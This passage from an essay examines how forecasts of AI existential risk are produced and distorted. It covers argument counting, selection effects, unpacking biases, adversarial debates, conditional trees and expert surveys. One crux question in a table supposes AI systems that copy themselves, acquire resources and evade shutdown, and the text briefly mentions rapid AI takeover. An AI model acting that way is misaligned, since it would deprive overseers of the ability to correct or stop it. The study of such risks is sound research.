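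Unstated links cause similar trouble. In *Discussion*, a chapter of the same thesis, Meyer considers a sentence whose writer accepts that current methods might achieve alignment but thinks economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might record the claims about alignment and incentives but lose the connection between them, which is the point of the sentence. Meyer argues in its defence that most people never map an argument at all, and that critics can at least correct a flawed diagram.

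### Why counting arguments misleads

Which side has more arguments depends on how they are counted. On existential risk, the podcast guests reached 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. But when the models grouped together arguments that relied on the same causal mechanism, they found 32 mechanisms on the pessimistic side and 38 on the optimistic side.

Many of the arguments also share assumptions. Fourteen of the pessimistic ones, from 12 guests, assumed that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten of the optimistic ones, from ten guests, assumed that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. A discovery that alignment is easy would undermine all 14 of those pessimistic arguments, and a superintelligence next year would refute all ten optimistic ones.

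The same thing happens within a single disagreement. The models found seven clashes between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, who expects AI to improve gradually and engineers to make it safe along the way. Four of them depended on a fifth, over whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, which left three root disagreements. Two of these depend on Yampolskiy's premise that humanity gets no second chance with an existential risk, so a reader might reasonably count only two root disagreements.

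Shared assumptions matter even more when somebody lists many routes to disaster. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the AI risk research group AI Impacts, sets out the usual case for worry before criticising it. The final step of that case is that if most superhuman, goal-directed AI systems have bad goals, the future could go badly by any of several routes, such as a rapid takeover. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that such systems will exist and have bad goals, and that each of five routes would then have an independent 50% chance of ending in disaster. Her probability of disaster is 15% if she counts one route and 29% if she counts all five. Adding more routes can never raise it above 30%, because they all depend on the same systems existing. If she mistook the five routes for unrelated arguments, each with a 15% chance of disaster, she would get 56%.

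### Who does the looking

The arguments on a list also depend on who looked for them. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere calls this a selection effect. He sees a small, intelligent community that has spent years producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community that has put as much effort into the opposing arguments.

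Members of his forecasting group compared the situation to Christian apologetics. More people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded reader will find that believers have an answer to every objection. Similarly, someone who finds the case for AI risk absurd usually works on something else, and the best sceptical argument never gets written. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The forecasters also pointed out that it doesn't make the conclusion false, since defenders of evolution had built up similar stocks of replies to creationists and were right.

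Some made-up numbers show how much selection could matter. A forecaster gives an alarming claim a 10% chance of being true, then learns that a group has found ten good arguments for it. Suppose the group had a 90% chance of finding that many if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. She should raise her probability to 50%. But if the group is clever and keen enough to have a 60% chance of finding ten good arguments for a false claim, she should raise it only to 14%.

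In a long reply to Sempere, someone who worked on communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that people have made plenty of effort to argue against the danger, but that it is the shallow effort of someone trying to win an argument at the office. The respondent also said that the debate is decades old and that the thousandth argument matters much less than the tenth, so readers can judge the main considerations for themselves. Nor, in the respondent's view, do the incentives clearly favour alarm, since machine learning researchers have reasons to say their own field is safe and far outnumber the people working on catastrophic risk. The respondent added that the institute itself started out trying to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and that it lost its first big donor after it became pessimistic.

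The reply also warned Sempere that his reasoning could let him dismiss any high estimate. If someone publishes mostly arguments for doom, he can suspect them of filtering the evidence, and if they publish equal numbers on each side, he can doubt that they believe doom is likely. Sempere answered that he was not accusing anyone of hiding evidence, because a group's arguments can be filtered even if every member is honest. He noted that nobody has a job at a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". He said that experiments, mathematical proof or very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but that fuzzy arguments would move him much less.

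The two sides nearly agree that the sceptical case is less developed. Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that scepticism about existential risk is prominent in the popular media but has received little rigorous treatment. Sometimes the worried side has catalogued the sceptics' arguments itself. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classified them, looked for the root causes of the scepticism and suggested ways to reduce it. A sceptic would probably have organised the survey differently. AI Impacts' counterarguments are more encouraging, because a group that studies the danger made a serious attempt at the opposing case.

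The number of good arguments for AI risk is weak evidence, and so is the shortage of rigorous arguments against it. But selection effects don't refute any particular argument. Sempere still estimated about a 10% chance of doom, and objected to people who gave 70% or 80% for catastrophe within their lifetimes.

### What people forget when a list leaves it out

Even a list compiled by perfectly balanced teams would be incomplete, so careful forecasters add an entry for everything else. Psychologists tested how well people estimate such an entry by asking them about car trouble.

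In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used the diagrams that engineers draw to break a failure down into its possible causes. Their tree for "a car fails to start" had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. One group of people saw this full tree, estimated what share of failures belonged on each branch, and gave 8% to "all other problems".

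A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches a total of 39%, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it 14%. A third group saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, and gave "all other problems" 23% when they should have given it 61%. Experienced car mechanics did somewhat better, but they still gave it 22% when they should have given it 44%, even though they knew about ignition systems.

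Another main result in *Fault Trees* is that people considered a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

People may neglect the causes a fault tree leaves out because they don't think of them, are unsure which branch a cause belongs on, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested all three explanations and concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that uncertainty about the branches adds to the problem. Reminding forecasters that a list is incomplete may therefore not help much if the missing causes still don't come to mind.

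### Unpacking

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains why splitting a possibility into parts makes it seem more likely. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although together they are the same event.

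Their explanation is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A gets a certain amount of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of A rather than B is its share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking A into A₁ and A₂ brings to mind things that the short description left in the background, so the support for the parts adds up to at least as much as the support for the whole:

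s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Unpacking a possibility into its parts should therefore make it seem more likely, and unpacking the alternative should make the original possibility seem less likely. Experiments confirmed both predictions. When people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, the total for the parts was less often too high, or was too high by a smaller amount.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a forecaster gives "an AI catastrophe by 2100" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe by 2100" a support of 9, so her probability is 10%. Then she reads a list that splits the catastrophe into a takeover by AI systems, an engineered plague and a war that AI starts. She gives each a support of 0.8, for a total of 2.4, and her probability rises to 2.4/11.4, or 21%. If she had instead read a list of ways for things to go well, and her support for "no catastrophe" had doubled to 18,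 her probability would have fallen to 1/19, or about 5%. In either case, she would have learned nothing about AI unless the list contained something she hadn't thought of.

### An "everything else" entry for AI

A forecaster working from a list of AI risk pathways will therefore probably assign too little probability to "everything else" if the list leaves pathways out, and too much to any pathway that the list splits into many. Carlsmith's addition of "a percentage point or two" for routes outside his premises is an estimate of "everything else". If he underestimated it by a factor of two to three, as the mechanics and the other participants did theirs, it should have been between 2 and 6 points, and his total should have been between 7% and 11% instead of roughly 6% or 7%.

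That comparison calls for caution. The participants knew that the car had failed to start, so their percentages had to add up to 100%, and whatever they took from "all other problems" went to the causes they could see. A list of AI risks has no fixed total, so a forecaster who misses a pathway will estimate too low a probability of catastrophe. She may also miss ways for people to prevent a catastrophe, which would make her estimate too high, and the experiments don't show which kind of omission is more common. The researchers could also compare the pruned trees with a full one, but nobody has a full tree for AI. The 32 pessimistic mechanisms from the podcast are only those that guests happened to mention.

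A research team can still measure how much its own list affects the answer. It can ask one group of forecasters for the total probability of catastrophe and another for the probability of each of the non-overlapping pathways on the list. If the second group's numbers add up to twice the first group's, the difference comes from the list, and the team should report both numbers together. It can also give a third group an equally detailed list of ways catastrophe might not happen.

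Researchers still can't use the gap between the groups to find a pathway that no one has thought of. To address that, they can look for more entries by interviewing experts who disagree or by asking AI systems to propose considerations. They can then check whether forecasters shown the longer list move probability from "everything else" to the new entries.

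## Interviews and structured debates between people who disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project in which participants, unlike the podcast guests, had to answer one another. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for this adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer.

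The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters had failed to converge. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

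Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for worry, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes together.

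After the debate, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes may have had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of how often other species died out once humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell slightly even though its median rose.

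Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments, they might expect different things to happen by 2030, they might expect different things in the longer run, or they might differ in outlook on matters well beyond AI.

### Had they heard the arguments?

Some readers of the tournament's results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never been properly exposed to the case for worry. The 2023 project gave moderate evidence against this. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. For the sceptical side, both groups listed the arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the worried side, both listed fast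 progress, an unsolved alignment problem and incentives to hurry.

Summarising an argument is easier than seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still thought that the other group had misunderstood them. But if 80 hours of reading and discussion didn't help the groups understand each other well enough to resolve their disagreement, a longer debate is unlikely to do much better.

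People who are new to the subject may change their minds more easily. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely 89 audience members thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

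The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because people chose from seven bands, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one band. With each answer counted as the middle of its band, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answers, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
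|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

Before the event, newcomers and experienced participants gave similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The pattern fits the 2023 result if arguments have most of their effect the first time someone hears them.

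The Harvard survey can't show whether the audience moved closer to the truth. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already 50% before the event, whereas AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. About half of the roughly 180 attendees did not complete both surveys. There was no comparison group, and nobody has held the same event with a sceptic as the main speaker. Kestin and Soares interpret the fact that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident as a sign that their beliefs really changed, but a persuasive speaker could have that effect even with bad arguments.

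### What would change their minds by 2030?

Events might change people's minds even if arguments don't. If both groups agreed that a certain AI capability would be very dangerous and disagreed only about whether it would arrive by 2030, most of their disagreement would vanish once 2030 came. To test this second explanation, participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and gave four questions about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

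The table gives each group's medians for six of the questions. For comparison, the worried group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
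| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction by 2100 at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

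The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would ignore it if alignment researchers changed theirs. One said that if these researchers hadn't convinced him by now, he wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed course. Economic growth, often discussed as a sign of how dangerous AI is becoming, would not change the view of the median member of either group.

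The question most likely to bring the groups together was about dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who starts at 0.20%, and a worried participant they call Yael, who starts at 22.9%. If evaluators find the capabilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap widens to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Blake goes to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, and the gap narrows to 19.2. Blake gives a yes a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which the researchers blend into 22.2%. The gap they should expect is then

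0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

which is about one point, or 5%, smaller than it is now. This was the middle result among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

Even that narrowing depends on using the blended probability of a yes, which is lower than Yael's. Weighted by her own 31.5%, her two possible estimates average out to the 22.9% she started with, as they must if she is coherent, so she expects no narrowing. Blake, who thinks a yes is less likely, expects the tests to lower her estimate on average.

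The sceptics also can't expect to change their estimates much. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Most of the disagreement must therefore remain until 2030, unless one side sees evidence it considers very unlikely.

Some of the answers are also hard to interpret. A participant who says that new AI regulation would raise her estimate may think that the rules would do harm, or that governments would pass them only if something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have answered in the second way, treating each event as evidence about the state of the world. That is the right way to estimate a conditional probability, but it means the answers can't be used to judge which policies would help.

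### Different timetables and different kinds of evidence

The third explanation, about the longer run, had much more support. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

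The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The worried group put a 40% probability on at least one of these happening in the next thousand years, and the sceptics put 30%. The worried group placed nearly all of its 40% before 2100.

| Period | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
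| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. It covers several different outcomes over a period for which nobody has a forecasting record. The sceptics' three medians add up to about 40% rather than their stated 30%, which can happen because each median may come from a different person. On the narrower question of whether AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the worried group gave 12%, which is 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%.

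Agreeing about the timetable would not necessarily settle the disagreement about danger either. The worried group put the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 at 43%, and the sceptics put it at 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every worried participant. But ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise their probability of catastrophe, eight said that it would lower it, and four said that it would make no difference. Some saw explosive growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

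There was also support for the fourth explanation, a difference in general outlook. The groups started from opposite reference classes and trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting and wanted to see AI systems actually do dangerous things. For example, on the alignment question in the table, both groups gave an agreed theoretical solution a 5% chance, but such a solution would cut the worried group's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' estimate unchanged.

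Improving an argument like Carlsmith's may not settle the matter, because careful estimates of each step will not increase the trust of a sceptic who distrusts long chains of reasoning. Some sceptics also treated the number of steps as a reason for a low estimate of the risk, while Yael thought, as Soares had argued against Carlsmith, that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right.

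The project can't show why the groups' outlooks differ. The organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while everyone in the worried group was a subject expert. Training, temperament and social circles could each explain the difference.

### Interviews that produce a tree

The people in the collaboration had to find cruxes while arguing with each other, but the Forecasting Research Institute also tried interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, held between 2022 and 2023. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network that starts from someone's current probability of an outcome, branches on whether some earlier event happens, and ends in a revised probability on each branch.

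Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then asked what could happen by around 2030 that was at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee brainstormed, chose the event that fit best and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They usually then did the same for about 2050 and 2070. Several experts said the exercise made them think in new ways.

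The researchers then turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions precise enough to have definite answers. One interviewee imagined AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of some important part of life, as a blacklist might. The resulting question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have frozen the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or done one of several similar things.

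### The value of information

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, a measure of how much someone expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer to a question. A question scores high if its answer has a reasonable chance of changing that person's estimate a lot.

The calculation starts from her uncertainty about the outcome. If she gives it probability p, her uncertainty in bits is

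H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A forecaster's uncertainty is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, where she has no idea, and 0 at 0% or 100%, where she is certain. The value of information is her uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have after hearing the answer.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster gives extinction 10%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears she will go to 30%, and if it doesn't she will go to 5%. Her uncertainty is 0.469 bits now, 0.881 bits after a yes and 0.286 bits after a no. On average she will be left with

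0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405 bits

so the question is worth 0.469 − 0.405 = 0.064 bits. Hearing the truth about extinction from a perfect oracle would remove all 0.469 bits, so the question is worth about 14% of the maximum. Now take a far more dramatic sign that would send her to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing. It is worth less than 6% of the maximum, because she will almost certainly learn nearly nothing.

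The percentage can be used to compare people who start from very different estimates. In the 2023 collaboration, the single best crux was worth about 5% of the maximum for the median worried participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

### Were the questions any better?

Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about one minute on each. The researchers chose 13 for a slower survey that took about 20 minutes a question, and later added two more. They also had superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets in the same way.

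The best platform question asked whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and it was worth 0.28% of the maximum. The best interview question was worth 6.3%. It asked whether, by 2050, AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, followed by a response that experts judged ineffective. Among questions due by 2030, interview questions were worth nine times as much on average as platform questions. For later dates the ratio was 11, but so few people took part that this could be due to chance.

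The platforms did not set out to find informative questions, so unsurprisingly a method designed to find them did better. The size of its advantage is uncertain because a few answers had a large effect. The question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first among those due by 2030, mostly because of one superforecaster. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so the question scored 25% of the maximum. The same person's answers in the earlier one-minute round had given it a score of 1.8%.

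Other ratings were just as unstable. For the 2030 questions, the quick and slow ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, had no value according to every superforecaster's answers in the quick round, but it ranked second in the slow round. So the study gives some evidence that interviews with experts produce better questions than the platforms do, but little evidence about which question is best.

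Eleven worried experts also rated some of the questions, and they valued different ones from the superforecasters. A question about whether there would still be no aligned, human-level AI by 2070 was worth nearly 15% of the maximum to the experts and 0.4% to the superforecasters. Both groups found questions about concrete harms from AI useful, which matches the 2023 sceptics' wish for demonstrations.

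### A tree that does not add up

McCaslin and colleagues drew a tree for the experts, and it can be checked with the law of total probability. The experts' average probability of extinction was 17%. They gave the event in which AI systems shut people out of ordinary life a 37% chance, and said that it would multiply their probability of extinction by 1.9, to about 32%. For the branches to average back to 17%, the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen would have to be

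(17% − 0.37 × 32%) / 0.63 = 8%

But the smallest multiplier in the experts' diagram is 0.6, which would lower 17% only to about 10%. If the figure on the "no" branch is between 10% and 17%, the tree averages to between 18% and 23%. The experts therefore appear to have given two inconsistent probabilities of extinction.

The mismatch comes from averaging the experts' numbers. Each expert's own numbers must be consistent, because the survey asked for the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened, and the "no" figure follows from these and the expert's starting estimate. The researchers explain that they averaged the experts' multipliers and then applied the result to the group's average starting estimate.

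Two made-up experts show what this does. Expert A starts at 30%, gives the event a 70% chance and would go to 36% if it happened, which is 1.2 times her starting point. To be coherent she must go to 16% if it doesn't. Expert B starts at 4%, gives the event a 10% chance and would go to 12%, three times his starting point, so he must go to 3.1% if it doesn't. On average they start at 17%, give the event a 40% chance, and have multipliers of 2.1 for a yes and 0.66 for a no. A tree drawn from those averages has branches ending at 35.7% and 11.1%, and

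0.40 × 35.7% + 0.60 × 11.1% = 21%

B's large multiplier applies to an event he thinks unlikely, but the averaged tree uses it as if he thought the event nearly as likely as A does. One of the real experts resembled B: he or she gave the event a 5% chance and expected a threefold increase if it happened. A second likely cause is that only five of the 11 experts answered this question, while the 17% is the average for the whole group.

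Averaging the experts' probabilities that the event and extinction both happen fixes this. Those probabilities are 25.2% for A and 1.2% for B, so the average is 13.2%. Dividing that by the 40% chance of the event gives 33% on the "yes" branch. The remaining 3.8 points of the 17% total, divided by the 60% chance of no event, give 6.3% on the "no" branch, and the tree averages back to 17%. This works only if the same people supply every number.

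Group medians can be inconsistent in the same way. In the quick version of the 2023 question about dangerous capabilities, the worried group's medians were 20% if the answer was yes and 12% if it was no. No weighted average of those equals the 25% the group started from.

### Have the forecasters updated?

The cruxes from both projects give forecasters a chance to show that they will update as they said they would. As of December 2026 the 2030 questions have three or four years left to run, but some forecasts already look too low. In 2023 the worried group put the chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 at 10%, and the sceptics put it at 20%. By March 2026 Kestin and Soares could point to AI systems that were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and had made new contributions to theoretical physics, so a yes now looks much more likely than either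 group thought. Both groups said a yes would hardly change their views, leaving the worried group's probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%.

All the superforecasters in the tree project had also taken part in the collaboration, so their earlier and later forecasts can be compared. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven who answered both surveys roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the increases may have been caused by the news of those months or by the later survey itself, which asked people to imagine 16 combinations of four alarming events. The second explanation would be a case of unpacking.

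McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether their new estimates match what they predicted. For the collaboration's best crux, evaluators could report the dangerous capabilities on any day, which would settle the question as yes. But the groups would move closer if the answer is no, and that can't be known until the end of 2030. Even then, the median worried participant expects to lower their estimate only from 25% to about 23%, less than half as much as the group's median fell in two months of 2023.

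## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

The debates of 2023 and the interviews drew on a few dozen people, some of whom worked on the subject for weeks. Surveys reach many more people, but each respondent spends only minutes on the questions. Forecasting tournaments fall somewhere in between. All of these methods require people to express how worried they are as a number, and the answer can depend heavily on how the organisers ask.

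The most recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed in waves since the summer of 2025. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

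| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

### What the scenarios add and hide

Asking about specific scenarios makes forecasters estimate risk under the same assumptions. Suppose two experts both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5%. The first thinks rapid AI progress is 90% likely and would carry a 5.5% risk, compared with 0.5% if progress is slow. The second thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely but would carry a 41% risk, compared with 1% if progress is slow. Only questions about each scenario would reveal that they disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how dangerous it would be.

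What the table leaves out is how likely each scenario is, so it contains no overall forecast. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario lies somewhere between 2% and 10%, the total is

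0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × (2% to 10%) + 0.23 × 10% = 3.8% to 7.8%

This is only a rough guide, since it mixes medians and averages from different waves. The 23% is also a forecast of how the panel would vote, not a probability of rapid progress, as a reader pointed out soon after the announcement. The question asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best description of what had happened. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The panel's eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included a more direct question about when the rapid scenario would arrive.

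The scenarios also stop in 2030. An expert who assumes slow progress until then can still expect very powerful AI in 2040, and the 2% by 2100 includes the risk from it. So the 2% is not an estimate of the risk in a world where AI stays a mere assistant.

### The 2022 tournament

Four years earlier the institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It involved 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, some pages long. Participants made their forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams. They could win cash prizes for explanations that their teammates voted the most useful.

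The researchers behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compare their own results with the tournament's final medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

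Only 29 AI experts took part, so their median could easily have been several times higher or lower with a different 29. The superforecasters' interval barely overlaps with the experts' interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the groups.

Discussion did not close the gap either. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who directs research at the institute, said that AI experts' estimates fell from 6% to 3% and superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger put little weight on this convergence because news during those months could have caused it. In the published paper, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially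 changed the other's views.

Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on a book by Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Participants also complained about the format. They mostly wrote comments to near-strangers, and one remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject. Better conversation might have helped a little, but the 2023 debates had much better conversation and barely changed anyone's mind either.

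The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for all causes together. The median expert put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the death of more than a tenth of humanity at 20%, compared with the superforecasters' 1% and 9%. The groups differed by a factor of six on extinction but only by a factor of about two on the less severe catastrophe. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They may think the world is fragile, but some people may also write larger numbers than others for the same degree of worry.

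### Four questions for AI researchers

The largest of these surveys, in October 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Everyone estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines become better and cheaper than people at every task. Each person also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| Event | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
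|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An extremely bad outcome, supposing machines outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. But the same thing happened in the 2022 round, so the gap probably isn't just chance in who got which question. It looks like the unpacking effect from the experiments on causes of death, because the wording about control describes how the event would happen.

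The doubling also exaggerates the difference. Most people answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a shift of four people in a hundred can double the median. If 47% of a group say 10% or more, the median is 5%, and if 51% do, it is 10%.

Wording mattered even more for dates. Half of the researchers got a list of years and gave the probability that a milestone would arrive by each, while the other half got a list of probabilities and gave the years. The first method gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task within 34 years, and the second gave the same chance within 17. The gap between tasks and jobs was larger. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.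 An argument like Carlsmith's, which starts with the chance of powerful AI by 2070, would look very different depending on which of these dates it used.

These answers are now three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran another round in 2024, but in late 2025 the results were still "coming soon".

### From 2% to one in 30 million

The largest wording effect came from members of the public. Alongside the tournament, Karger's team recruited several hundred people through the paid-study website Prolific and asked them about the same risks. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between the superforecasters' and the experts', and Karger at first thought the team could have just asked random people on the internet instead of running the tournament.

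The team then asked the same people again, after showing them the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (about one in 300,000). This time they answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million for human extinction and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000, though nobody had learned anything about AI in between. Taken at face value, a 2% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent to 160 million expected deaths, while a one in 30 million chance is equivalent to about 270. A government that accepted the 2% estimate would treat AI as an emergency, while one that accepted the lower estimate would consider it a smaller concern than lightning.

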